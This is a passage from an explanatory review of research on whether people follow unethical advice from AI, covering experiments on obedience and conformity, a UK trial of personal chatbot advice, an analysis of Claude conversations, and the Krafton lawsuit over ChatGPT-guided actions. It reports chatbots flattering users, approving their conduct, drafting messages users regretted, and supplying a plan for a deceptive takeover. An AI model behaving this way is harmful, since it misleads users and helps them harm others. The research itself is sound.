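The next experiment manipulated this fear by telling half of the participants that the manager would assess everything they did, including how much they gave to earthquake relief. The rest learned that the manager would assess their work but ignore the donation. When the manager would assess the donation, compliance was 0.72 with a human manager and 0.50 with an AI manager. When the manager would ignore it, compliance averaged 0.26, with no significant difference between human and AI managers.

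This is better evidence that being judged matters, but the manipulation changed more than whether employees felt judged. An assessment that covers donations may affect their careers, which gives them a practical reason to donate. They might donate more when the manager is human because they expect a human to be more impressed by generosity than an algorithm would be. All the experiments also measured what people said they would do in an imaginary job, where donating costs them nothing.

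Xu and colleagues disagree with Lanz and colleagues about whether a humanlike AI has more influence. In their last experiment, compliance was 0.62 with an AI that introduced itself in the first person as "Archie", 0.42 with one described in the third person, and 0.72 with a human. A friendly introduction may make people care more about what an AI thinks of them, which is different from making them believe that it has feelings. Alternatively, people may welcome a humanlike AI that asks for charity but resent one that calls for a parent to be punished.

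### Why the results conflict

Most of these experiments suggest that people obey an AI less than a human, but the Polish shock experiment found no difference. Its small size partly explains this. With a margin of error of 21 points, it could easily have missed a gap like the 12 points that Maj and colleagues found. But it could hardly have missed the 40-point gap from Manitoba, so the situations must also differ in some important way.

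One possible explanation is that the participants who pressed the shock buttons were obeying the people behind the robot, since they must have known that people had organised the experiment. The Manitoba researchers make a similar suggestion in a passage quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, where they write that participants may deflect authority from the robot to a person. They had also told their participants that the study was helping the engineering department to test the robot, so anyone who put up with it was doing its makers a favour.

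If people obey robots because of the people behind them, obedience should fall when those people seem less respectable. Moving the shock experiment out of the university did not reduce obedience in *Doubting the power of prestige*, but this removed only the university's name, not the researchers. To test whether participants would obey the robot without the researchers' authority, an experimenter could have a human disown its orders halfway through, for instance by saying that the robot has departed from its program, and see who carries on.

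The tasks differ too. Someone giving shocks takes ten small steps in quick succession, each hardly worse than the one before, while someone renaming files has 80 minutes to question why they are obeying a toy-like robot. In the pay-cut experiments, participants could move part of the way to the supervisor's figure, so a slight loss of respect for the supervisor would show up in their answers. It may not show up at a shock machine, where a person can only press the next button or stop.

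The most consistent result in the studies of AI supervisors is that people followed unethical instructions from an AI less than those from a human. In the four experiments by Lanz and colleagues, adherence to the AI was 64 to 77 per cent of adherence to an ordinary or compassionate human, whether the money was real or imaginary. If that carries over to workplaces, replacing a human boss with an AI would make unethical instructions somewhat less effective. It could still do more harm overall, because one system can send the same instruction to thousands of employees.

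### A chatbot with no power over its user

The assistant on the seller's phone can't cut her pay or assess her work, so she can obey it only if she wrongly thinks it ranks above her. *When Humans Obey AI*, a preprint that introduces a questionnaire on the subject, defines obedience to AI as a tendency to see AI systems as legitimate authorities and defer to their directives. People may see AI systems that way even if no one has given them authority, so the seller could make this mistake.

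But the experiments suggest that an AI has much less influence of this kind when it has no power. In the earthquake experiment, people complied at 0.50 with an AI manager that would assess their donation, and at about half that level with managers who would ignore it. A chatbot is more like a manager who ignores the donation. It also lacks a body. Dolinski reports an experiment, with 40 people in each of four conditions, in which people obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room. If people obey partly to avoid an awkward confrontation, a chatbot is one of the easiest advisers to defy, because the seller can close the window.

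Giving a machine authority may even make it less persuasive. Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat found in 2021 that a small robot changed people's answers in attention and memory tasks more often when it acted as a peer than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. This finding and the failure of the bluntest reply in Milgram's experiments suggest that phrasing a chatbot's advice as an order would make it little more persuasive.

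Obedience also doesn't explain the results of the main experiment on advice to lie. The researchers were in charge, and they had told everyone to report accurately. Participants who followed the AI's advice to lie were therefore disobeying the researchers, unless they thought the researchers approved of the advice.

Advisers without authority can still be very influential. In UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a robot's random advice changed the minds of about two-thirds of people in simulated life-or-death decisions, although they knew the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong. Their response looks more like doubt about their own judgement than obedience.

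None of these experiments compared the same unethical message from an AI with power over people and from an AI without it. The pay-cut scenario could easily be adapted to do this, with CompNet as a supervisor for some participants and an optional tool for others, while a third group reconsidered their figure without CompNet. If participants followed the supervisor and the tool equally, being in charge would add nothing. If they followed the supervisor more, the researchers could ask how wrong they thought the cut was. People who increased the cut but still thought it wrong would have obeyed or feared a penalty, while people who had come to think it fair would have been persuaded. Adding a group whose supervisor could never find out what they recommended would help separate obedience from fear.

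For now, obedience is a more plausible explanation at the dealership than at the seller's kitchen table. Even there, the software has only the authority management gives it. If her manager told staff they could ignore its messages without consequences, the messages would become advice.

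## Conforming to what others seem to think

The seller has no boss to obey, but she may still care what other people do and think. If her assistant's advice gave her the impression that most private sellers keep quiet about old repairs, she may have kept quiet because she thought others did. This would be conformity, which means changing a judgement or an act to match what others think or do. Unlike obedience, conformity doesn't require an order, and it can happen without the other sellers knowing about her.

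### Asch's lines

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a line and asked which of three others had the same length. People who answered alone were right 99 per cent of the time. Asch then put each participant in a group with six to eight actors, who all gave the same wrong answer aloud in 12 of the 18 rounds. On average, participants gave that answer too in 37 per cent of those rounds (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, *Humans Conform to Robots*, 2018).

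Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard proposed in 1955 that people conform for two reasons. Under informational influence, they take other people's views as evidence of what is true or right. Under normative influence, they go along with others to be accepted, or at least to avoid disapproval. The seller might conclude from other sellers' silence that saying nothing is acceptable, which would be informational influence. Or she might fear that her brother would laugh at her for giving away £2,000, which would be normative influence.

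Asch's participants could see the right answer, so most of those who conformed probably did so to avoid standing out. Letting people answer in private can test this. Someone who only fears disapproval should go back to their own answer, while someone who takes the group's answer as evidence should still give it.

### What others do and what they approve of

The seller's beliefs about what most people do (the descriptive norm) can differ from her beliefs about what they approve of (the injunctive norm). She could think that nine in ten private sellers hide old repairs and that nine in ten people would disapprove of it.

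Either belief could lead her to keep quiet. If hiding repairs is common, buyers may already allow for it in their offers, so her silence would mislead them less. If most people approve of it, they may have a good reason, and her friends are unlikely to think less of her.

Believing that everyone does something wrong can also give people an excuse to do it, which makes conformity hard to distinguish from self-serving justification. But an excuse only helps people do what they are already tempted to do. Learning that most sellers *disclose* old repairs should make a seller who conforms more likely to disclose hers, while a seller who only wants an excuse will ignore this information or find a reason to doubt it.

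AI could lead people to conform in two ways. People might treat a single AI as a summary of what most people think, since it learned from their writing. Or several AI agents might seem like a group whose disapproval is unpleasant. Most of the experiments concern groups.

### Moral judgements under pressure from avatars

In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) tested whether groups can change judgements of moral character. Participants read 20 short descriptions of people's behaviour, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula over bad grades, and judged privately whether each person was mainly good or mainly bad. About two weeks later they judged the same people again, after three others had given the opposite of the participant's earlier answer.

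In the first study, 103 Polish students did this in a room with three actors, and changed 43 per cent of their judgements. In the second, 138 British students wore virtual-reality headsets and saw three avatars. The researchers told some of them that other participants controlled the avatars, and others that AI did. Participants changed 30 per cent of their judgements with the supposedly human avatars and 26 per cent with the AI ones, a difference that is not statistically significant.

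These percentages overstate conformity, because some people would have changed their minds anyway and no group answered twice without pressure. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgements are fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 over roughly a week. But if a yes-or-no judgement splits people evenly, a correlation of r between two rounds means that (1 − r)/2 of the answers change, which is 15 to 20 per cent without any pressure. The AI avatars may therefore have changed only 6 to 11 per cent of judgements, and perhaps fewer, since the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous behaviour.

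If the true effect is that small, the experiment also can't show that AI avatars are as influential as human ones. The confidence interval is consistent with the human avatars having changed up to nine percentage points more of the judgements than the AI avatars did. The larger figure for people in the room isn't directly comparable either, because the two studies took place in different countries and the avatars' answers appeared silently on a whiteboard.

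Bocian and colleagues think informational influence is the more likely explanation, because it is hard to see why anyone would want an algorithm's acceptance. Participants also rarely changed their answers when they had little doubt. In the case with the least conformity, only 7 of 103 people went along with the actors. That fits informational influence, but it would also happen if people were more likely to change their answers on ambiguous cases whatever the actors said.

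### A single AI compared with a human majority

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to that of one person with one chatbot. At a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank, 165 people answered moral dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing some people to save others. Some participants answered on a video call with six actors. Others heard what they believed was an AI system, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings of a robotic voice. The supposed AI gave some of these participants only its answer, and gave others a sentence or two of moral reasoning as well. In most of the dilemmas, the actors and the supposed AI gave answers that the researchers expected participants to reject.

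The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did, while the AI that gave only answers had clearly less influence. It is hard to tell how large these effects were because the paper defines conformity as closeness to answers derived from a control group that heard nobody else's opinion. Taken literally, that would be the opposite of conformity.

The clearest result comes from comparing people's spoken answers with those they then wrote in private. The two differed in 56 per cent of cases with the actors, but in at most 2.6 per cent with the AI. People often told the group things they didn't believe, but rarely did this with the AI. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." This is good evidence that a human group exerts normative influence and that a lone AI exerts hardly any.

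The result about reasons seems to contradict the experiments by Landes and colleagues and by Krügel and colleagues, in which a recommendation worked about as well without an argument as with one. The results may differ because some of the answers were stranger than others. Participants who heard a repugnant answer without an explanation tended to conclude that the AI needed more training, but unexplained advice to take a higher offer for a laptop doesn't look like a malfunction.

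Some participants treated the AI as a store of society's morals. One said in an interview that it "probably has all these moral norms uploaded into him". But Venerina and colleagues used the interviews only as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common this view is or whether it changed anyone's answers.

### Robots in groups

Early attempts to repeat Asch's experiment with robots mostly failed to reproduce his result. Salomons and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which four humanoid robots gave wrong answers about line lengths and verb tenses. People conformed to human actors in these tasks but not to the robots. Shiomi and Hagita also found no significant conformity to robots in the line task, even when the robots coordinated their movements.

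Salomons and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy. They had 30 people play a card game with three small snowman-shaped robots, choosing which of six drawings best matched a word. The choice was a matter of interpretation, although the game announced a "correct" card after each round. In six rounds, all three robots chose the same card, which was different from the participant's. People who could see the robots' choices before giving a final answer switched to the robots' card 29 per cent of the time. People who couldn't see them switched to it 6 per cent of the time, a kind of baseline that the avatar experiment lacked.

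Most of the influence seems to have been informational. When participants explained why they had switched, 69 per cent mentioned the robots' intelligence or the strength of numbers, and nobody mentioned peer pressure. No one switched on the one word where a card was an obvious match. However, participants rated the pressure they felt higher than the control group did, so normative influence may have played some part.

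Participants also learned from the robots' mistakes. After switching to a card that turned out to be right, they followed the robots in 55 per cent of the next such rounds, compared with 29 per cent after switching to a wrong one. But in the experiments by Landes and colleagues, a chatbot's record of absurd advice made no detectable difference. The robots gave no reasons, so people could judge them only by their record, whereas they could read the chatbot's latest advice and judge it for themselves.

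Age may also affect whether people conform. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) cites a 2018 experiment by Vollmer and colleagues in which children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist.

### Groups of AI agents

Newer experiments use language models in place of robots. Most ask about facts or opinions, not about right and wrong.

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of speakers differed. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one agent moved slightly away from it. Five agents were not significantly more persuasive than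 one, perhaps because some people resisted such obvious pressure.

Participants who faced several opposing agents rated the pressure to agree at about 3.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.9 for those who faced one. One participant compared the agents to a clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But when asked directly whether they had felt pressured, only 6 of the 30 people with five agents and 1 of the 31 with a single agent said yes.

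Song and colleagues conclude that the agents exerted normative but not informational influence, since ratings of informational influence did not rise with the number of agents. But those ratings are a doubtful measure, because one of the questions asked whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision. Participants could answer yes whether the agents had persuaded them or they had only wanted to fit in.

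Other experiments suggest that groups of AI agents influence people more on facts than on values. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss one factual statement and one matter of opinion with three GPT-4o agents. Depending on the participant, all three agents disagreed with them throughout, only one did, or the number disagreeing grew from one to three. A unanimous majority changed people's views on factual statements fastest and furthest, but the number of agents disagreeing made little difference on matters of opinion.

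According to *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, a fuller account of the same experiment, the factual statements included "Koalas belong to the bear family". The matters of opinion included whether customers must always tip and whether online meetings are more efficient. The researchers call these questions "normative", but nobody had to judge wrongdoing, and few people hold strong views on these topics.

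In *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), 72 students in Heidelberg answered questions alone and then again after seeing the answers of three bots that were labelled as bots. They made 63 per cent of the possible shift towards the bots on general knowledge, but only 23 per cent on economic policy. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different formulas and nobody answered twice without seeing the bots. The direction of the gap matches what Lee and Lee found.

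### When agreement is good evidence

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested only factual judgments. Across its experiments, 348 participants predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They then saw predictions from one or more AI models and could change their answers. The number of models mattered less than whether they agreed. The table shows the results for three models. When the models were split, it counts the majority's prediction as the models' answer.

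| Task | Switched to the AIs' answer: unanimous / split | Kept a correct answer when the AIs were wrong: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% / 44% | 21% / 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% / 28% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 63% / 35% | 32% / 65% |

A single dissenting model made people much more likely to trust their own judgement. Similarly, in Asch's research, one ally was enough to make people less likely to conform to the majority.

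Giving way to a unanimous panel is partly reasonable. Each model was right 70 per cent of the time. If the models' errors were independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous answer from three models would be right with probability 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93 per cent. A two-to-one majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time. But all the models had learned from the same 500 examples, so they probably shared some errors, which would make a unanimous answer less than 93 per cent likely to be right.

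There was little sign of normative influence. Participants rated the pressure they felt between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the pressure was no higher with more models. In one of the nine groups, people who felt more pressure also switched more often, but with nine tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result more than a third of the time.

An AI can also influence people by the way it responds to advice given to them both. Sasaki and Inaba had an AI agent try to persuade 480 people to eat more healthily. For some participants, it tried to persuade a second AI agent at the same time. Participants' attitudes changed more when the second agent accepted the advice, and less when it resisted. This study again concerned attitudes rather than morality, and the advice was good for the participants.

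*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, shows that software can influence how much people disagree by choosing which moral dilemmas to ask them about. Deng, Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each participant's choices, then selected dilemmas on which two people's models disagreed. The two people disagreed more often on these dilemmas than on ones an untrained model had selected, by about six percentage points. Participants never saw any AI's opinion, so the experiment didn't test conformity or the influence of advice.

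### One person and one chatbot

Much of this research applies only loosely to the seller, because she faces one assistant, not a panel, and group pressure should hardly affect her. In the experiment by Song and colleagues, only one person in 31 felt pressured by a single agent. People in the Sberbank laboratory had almost no trouble contradicting a lone AI, in private or aloud. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a meta-analysis of one-to-one encounters, found that people perceive artificial agents as less socially present than humans.

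The same meta-analysis found that people generally align with an artificial partner about as much as with a human one. Selfish advice from a single AI affected decisions in Wolff's everyday dilemmas, so a group isn't necessary for such advice to work either. If this is conformity at all, it is probably informational.

The seller's assistant could change her beliefs about other private sellers by stating a descriptive norm, such as that most of them never mention a repaired dent. She might believe the same claim if she read it in a car magazine, so this kind of influence would not depend on the adviser being an AI.

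There is little evidence that people treat an AI as a summary of humanity. In the main experiment on advice to lie, some participants knew that their advice came from a model that had learned from a huge amount of text, while others knew that one stranger had written theirs. If the first group had taken the advice as a summary of common opinion, they should have thought lying more common or more acceptable than the second group did, but they did not.

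An AI's advice would also be a poor summary of what other people think. Models learn from what people write, which may reflect what people approve of more than what they do. Developers then train the models further to answer in particular ways, and the resulting chatbots approve of their users' conduct far more often than people do. If the seller took her assistant's approval as a sign of what her neighbours would think, she would probably overestimate their approval.

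She could also create a small group herself, since some services already send one question to several models and show the answers side by side. If three assistants all told her to keep quiet, she might count this as three separate opinions, although the models had probably learned from much of the same text. In Lee and Lee's experiment, participants were suspicious of such agreement when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and some held to their own view more firmly as a result. Assistants from different companies might sound independent enough to avoid this suspicion.

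### Do beliefs about others change first?

None of the experiments with groups of AI agents appears to have measured participants' beliefs about what other people do or approve of. Leib and colleagues measured these beliefs, but only after the die roll. Abeler and colleagues changed beliefs about how common lying is without changing how much people lied. So even if AI advice changes such beliefs, that may not be why people lie more.

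To test this explanation, researchers would first need to measure what participants believe about others after they receive the advice but before they roll the die. They could ask participants to guess what share of earlier participants had over-reported their rolls, and pay them for accurate guesses so that they have less reason to give a convenient answer. The question might make people think about honesty, so another group should roll without answering it.

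Timing alone would not settle the matter, because someone who has decided to lie may adopt a convenient belief before acting. A better test would correct the belief. After participants read either advice to lie or no advice, half of them would learn that only about one earlier participant in twenty had claimed a false six, which is roughly what the main experiment found without advice. If advice works by making lying seem common, it should have much less effect on people who know this figure. The figure might discourage lying for other reasons, such as suggesting that the researchers can detect it, but this should also affect people who read no advice, so comparing them with people who read the advice would largely remove the problem.

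Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, it would need about 190 people in each of its four groups if the correction eliminated the 0.61-point effect that AI advice to lie had in the main experiment. If the correction halved the effect, each group would need about 760. If beliefs about how common lying is account for only about 0.07 points, as the regression by Leib and colleagues suggests, each would need more than 14,000.

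Another version could test injunctive norms by telling participants how few people consider over-reporting appropriate. To test whether people treat an AI as a summary of what others think, the researchers could give everyone the same AI text, but tell some that the model had learned from millions of people's writing and others that it had learned from one person's. The text should change beliefs about others more in the first group. If it did, and lying rose along with that change, there would at last be some evidence that people follow an AI because they think it reflects what everyone else thinks.

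## Whether people act on AI advice outside the laboratory

The car seller chose her assistant, described the sale in her own words and has to face the buyer. Most participants in the experiments did none of these things. Researchers designed the situation and gave them a text about it, and in the die-rolling task nobody could gain more than £2.50 by lying.

These differences could make advice either more or less influential in daily life than in the laboratory. Advice may sway the seller more because she asked for it, but she also has time to reconsider, talk to her brother, or worry that the buyer will find out and sue.

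Even a perfect experiment on advice would measure only part of what matters. A rough estimate of how much wrongdoing AI advice causes needs three quantities:

extra wrongdoing = share of people who ask × share of answers that favour the wrong act × increase in wrongdoing among people who get such an answer

In the main experiment, AI advice to lie raised the share of people claiming a false six by about 14 percentage points. Suppose it has the same effect on sellers with a hidden repair, one in ten of them asks an AI, and 30 per cent of its answers favour silence. Then 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.14, or about 4 in every 1,000 of these sellers, would hide the repair because of the advice. If half of them asked and 90 per cent of the answers favoured silence, it would be 63 in 1,000. The formula leaves out sellers who would have hidden a repair but disclose it because of honest advice. We can't tell from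 experiments which figure is closer, because they don't show how often people ask such questions.

### A trial of personal advice

The best evidence that people act on AI advice in their own lives comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their choice of health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent returned to answer questions, including whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

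Of the people who had discussed personal issues with the chatbot, 75.6 per cent said they had followed its advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to people who had talked about hobbies, and 59.5 per cent of them said they had followed those. The difference is about 16 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 22.

Nobody checked what participants had done. Some may have misremembered, or told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Someone who had acted on just one of the many suggestions in a long conversation might also reasonably say that they had followed the advice. Above all, the trial had no group that faced the same issues without getting any advice. A man the chatbot told to see a doctor about his knee may have been planning to go anyway.

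Participants were more likely to report following advice if it had surprised them. This suggests that they weren't only doing what they had already planned, because advice that confirmed their plans should not have been surprising. But this is only a correlation, and participants' intention to follow the advice, stated right after the conversation, also strongly predicted whether they reported following it.

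Luettgau and colleagues see no sign of algorithm aversion in their results, but the trial can't rule it out, because no participant got advice from a person. People might have followed a human adviser even more often.

### Whether people followed riskier advice less

Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate how consequential each piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how much time it would take, then combined these ratings into a measure of stakes. People reported following high-stakes advice more than 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers conclude that users don't adjust their reliance on AI to the stakes.

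This conclusion is a little too strong. The estimate pointed towards people following advice less often when the stakes were higher, and its interval only just included no effect. Apparently only seven participants received advice in the highest of the five categories, so the trial provides very little evidence about momentous decisions. The severity of the person's problem did make some difference. People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow the advice, and those who described their problem as very severe were the least likely, though 62 per cent of them still said they had.

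Advice can also be high-stakes without being bad. Leaving a job, for example, is hard to reverse but may be sensible. Participants could have followed seriously harmful advice only if it slipped past an automated filter, which checked every reply and replaced those it flagged as harmful. The researchers later judged 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one.

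The trial is reasonable evidence that people follow AI advice, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they follow unethical advice. Many participants followed advice about their health or career. Doing so often takes effort and seldom requires an excuse, so self-serving justification can't be the only reason people follow AI advice. Obedience is also unlikely to explain much, because the chatbot had no power over participants and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution.

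The evidence on flattery is mixed. Overall, people did not follow a more sycophantic chatbot's advice more often, but when the researchers analyzed the components of sycophancy separately, flattery and validation-seeking in the conversation were both linked to following the advice. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and people who seek validation may differ from others in many ways.

Giving the chatbot personal information about participants raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The researchers chose at random which participants' information the chatbot received, so this is better evidence of a cause. They think the information made the advice fit people's circumstances better. If so, an assistant that knew about the seller's debts might also give a more persuasive reason to keep quiet, but nobody in the trial faced that kind of temptation.

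### What people tell Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. These people had chosen to consult an AI and had asked their own questions. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. A small version of Claude first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger version then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, two of which are relevant here.

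One scale measured how much users left moral judgements to Claude. A user who regularly asked for verdicts, such as whether they were a good person, would count as moderate, and one who trusted only Claude's ethical guidance would count as severe. The other scale measured how much users left decisions and actions that depend on personal values to Claude. For example, some asked Claude what to say to a partner at every step and seemed to send its words unchanged. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but being within one level is not a very demanding standard on a four-level scale.

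Severe cases were rare on both scales, occurring in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or worse on at least one of these two scales or a third, which measured the risk of false beliefs. When users handed over moral judgements, they nearly always asked outright for a verdict and rarely disputed it.

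Users who ask for a verdict may not act on it, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had acted against their own values. They found such signs in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 18,000 such conversations daily. Typically, someone sent a former partner, a relative or a romantic interest a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. They told Claude things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things".

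Regret was one of the main signs the researchers used to find these cases, so the cases do not show that most people who send AI-written messages regret it. People who were happy with their messages would seldom have been counted. Others may have regretted a message without telling Claude. The researchers therefore regard their figure as a likely minimum. They found no users whom Claude had led to make moral judgements against their own values, but they could have found such a user only if the person noticed this and said so in the same conversation.

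In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had taken on false beliefs. Most of these users, by contrast, went on believing what Claude had confirmed. Someone who similarly came to believe that a wrong act was fine would not regret it, so the method would miss them.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with at least a moderate risk of distorting beliefs, judgements or actions. They gave much less approval to conversations with signs that a user had acted against their values. People seem to like this kind of help until it goes wrong, which is consistent with the experiments in which people preferred an AI that flattered them.

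Very little of this evidence concerns wrongdoing. Sending an ex a message in someone else's words is usually unwise rather than unethical. The first step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so it probably excluded anyone who openly asked how to cheat a buyer. The car seller's question might have stayed in, but the researchers would not have known what she did at the sale.

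### What the conversations suggest about motives

Some users put Claude in charge, calling it "Master", asking its permission for everyday decisions and saying that it knew best. People can therefore show something like obedience to a chatbot that has no power over them, although this was rare and some of it was role-play. Users more often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, which is more consistent with trust than with obedience. Users who treated Claude as an authority more often showed signs of having acted on distorted beliefs or against their own values, but they may have been more suggestible to begin with.

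One group of conversations comes closer to the behaviour studied in this research. Users in conflict with neighbours, relatives or business opponents asked Claude who was right, received harsh verdicts on the other side, and used these to justify increasingly aggressive actions. They may have wanted an excuse to attack, or they may have sincerely believed Claude's verdict. Researchers can't tell which from the conversations, because users with either motive would ask "am I wrong?" and welcome the answer. The description also comes from an AI-written summary of many conversations, and Sharma and colleagues warn that such summaries are not always accurate.

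"You made me do stupid things" sounds like displacement of responsibility, but the user said it after the message had backfired. Displacement can explain why people follow advice only if they feel less responsible before they act. Someone who accepted full responsibility when sending the message might still look for someone to blame later.

### ChatGPT and the Subnautica studio

A court case provides much better evidence of what someone did after consulting an AI. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million, and agreed to pay up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. It also promised to leave the studio's two founders and Ted Gill, who later became its chief executive, in control of the studio, and to fire them only for serious wrongdoing such as intentional dishonesty. Krafton fired all three in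 July 2025.

The former owners sued in Delaware, and the judge, Lori Will, ruled in their favour in March 2026. The judgment, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), draws on internal messages and testimony to reconstruct what happened.

In May 2025 Krafton's forecasts showed that the sequel, *Subnautica 2*, would probably trigger an extra payment of about $192 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the company had already overpaid and feared looking like a "pushover". He began considering firing the three leaders. On 2 June a colleague, Maria Park, warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the money and might face a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT and got a similar answer, that the payment would be difficult to cancel. He complained to Park that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around".

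Kim kept using ChatGPT and, at its suggestion, set up a task force to negotiate a smaller payment or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the negotiations failed, ChatGPT wrote a strategy that included telling the public that quality and fans' trust came first, locking down the right to publish the game on the online shop Steam, and preparing materials for a legal defence.

Will found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" over the next month. It locked the studio out of Steam and falsely told fans in a post that the founders were considering an invitation to lead work on the sequel again. It then fired the three leaders, supposedly because they planned to release the game too early. During the lawsuit it switched to other reasons, which Will judged to be pretexts. Will reinstated Gill and gave the former owners more time to earn the extra payment.

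The two sides settled before the court decided how much Krafton owed. Zwiezen (2026) reported in *Long Legal Battle Over Subanutica 2 Ends With Bonuses & CEO Leaving* that the settlement included bonuses and that Gill was leaving voluntarily.

Will was interpreting a contract, not judging Kim's morals, but most people would consider it wrong to mislead fans and invent reasons for firing someone. It is less clear how much of this was ChatGPT's idea. Fortune (2026) reported that Kim used it "to engineer the removal" of Gill. But Kim was thinking about firing the leaders before he turned to ChatGPT, and the recommendations Will quotes don't include firing them or lying to fans.

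### Which explanations fit the case

Kim wanted to avoid the payment before he asked ChatGPT about it, and he continued after both Park and the chatbot gave him discouraging answers. He seems to have been looking for an adviser who would say yes, though he may not have needed ChatGPT to make the takeover seem acceptable. He had already written that a company director who let himself be a pushover would be failing in his legal duty.

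His questions also changed, from whether Krafton could cancel the payment to what it should do if the other side refused a deal. ChatGPT's main contribution seems to have been a plan. None of the six explanations covers this well, because they all concern why someone becomes willing to do wrong, and Kim may have been willing already. The die-rolling experiments could not have detected this kind of influence, since nobody needs help to report a 2 as a 6. The car seller might need help, for example to write an advert that was true in every sentence but drew attention away from the repaired door.

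Obedience fits the case badly, since Kim ran the company and ChatGPT had no authority over him. There is also no sign that he regarded it as a moral expert, although he may have trusted its grasp of business and law. If he hoped to blame it, he went about this oddly, because he admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant conversations. (He may have had other reasons for deleting them.)

The missing conversations make the remaining explanations hard to test. ChatGPT's early answer was unwelcome, so it did not simply flatter him, but it may have become more accommodating as he continued. If it also presented the plan as what companies normally do in such disputes, conformity could have contributed.

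We also can't know what Kim would have done without ChatGPT. Krafton had its own lawyers and a head of strategy, Richard Yoon, who suggested on 27 June that it might be easier to "just do a takeover". They might have devised much the same plan. The case shows that a powerful person can carry out an AI's recommendations in a serious dispute, doing great harm to others and eventually to his own company. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because such conduct becomes public only if someone sues and enough messages survive.

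### Connecting advice to conduct

To find out how often people do wrong because of AI advice, researchers would need to know both what the AI said and what people did next. Used-car sales would suit such a study, because insurers have records of many collisions. With sellers' permission, researchers could compare these records with what sellers told buyers.

They could then wait for an AI company to release a model that recommends disclosure more often. Suppose that after the release, the share of sellers who hide a collision falls from 60 to 50 per cent among those who consult this company's assistant, and from 60 to 58 per cent among those who consult other assistants. The new model would appear to have reduced concealment by (60 − 50) − (60 − 58) = 8 percentage points.

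This estimate would be wrong if sellers who wanted permission to keep quiet had switched to a more lenient assistant, so the researchers would have to track who switched. But the switching would also suggest that some sellers wanted permission, because people who only wanted reliable advice would have little reason to leave an assistant that recommended honesty.
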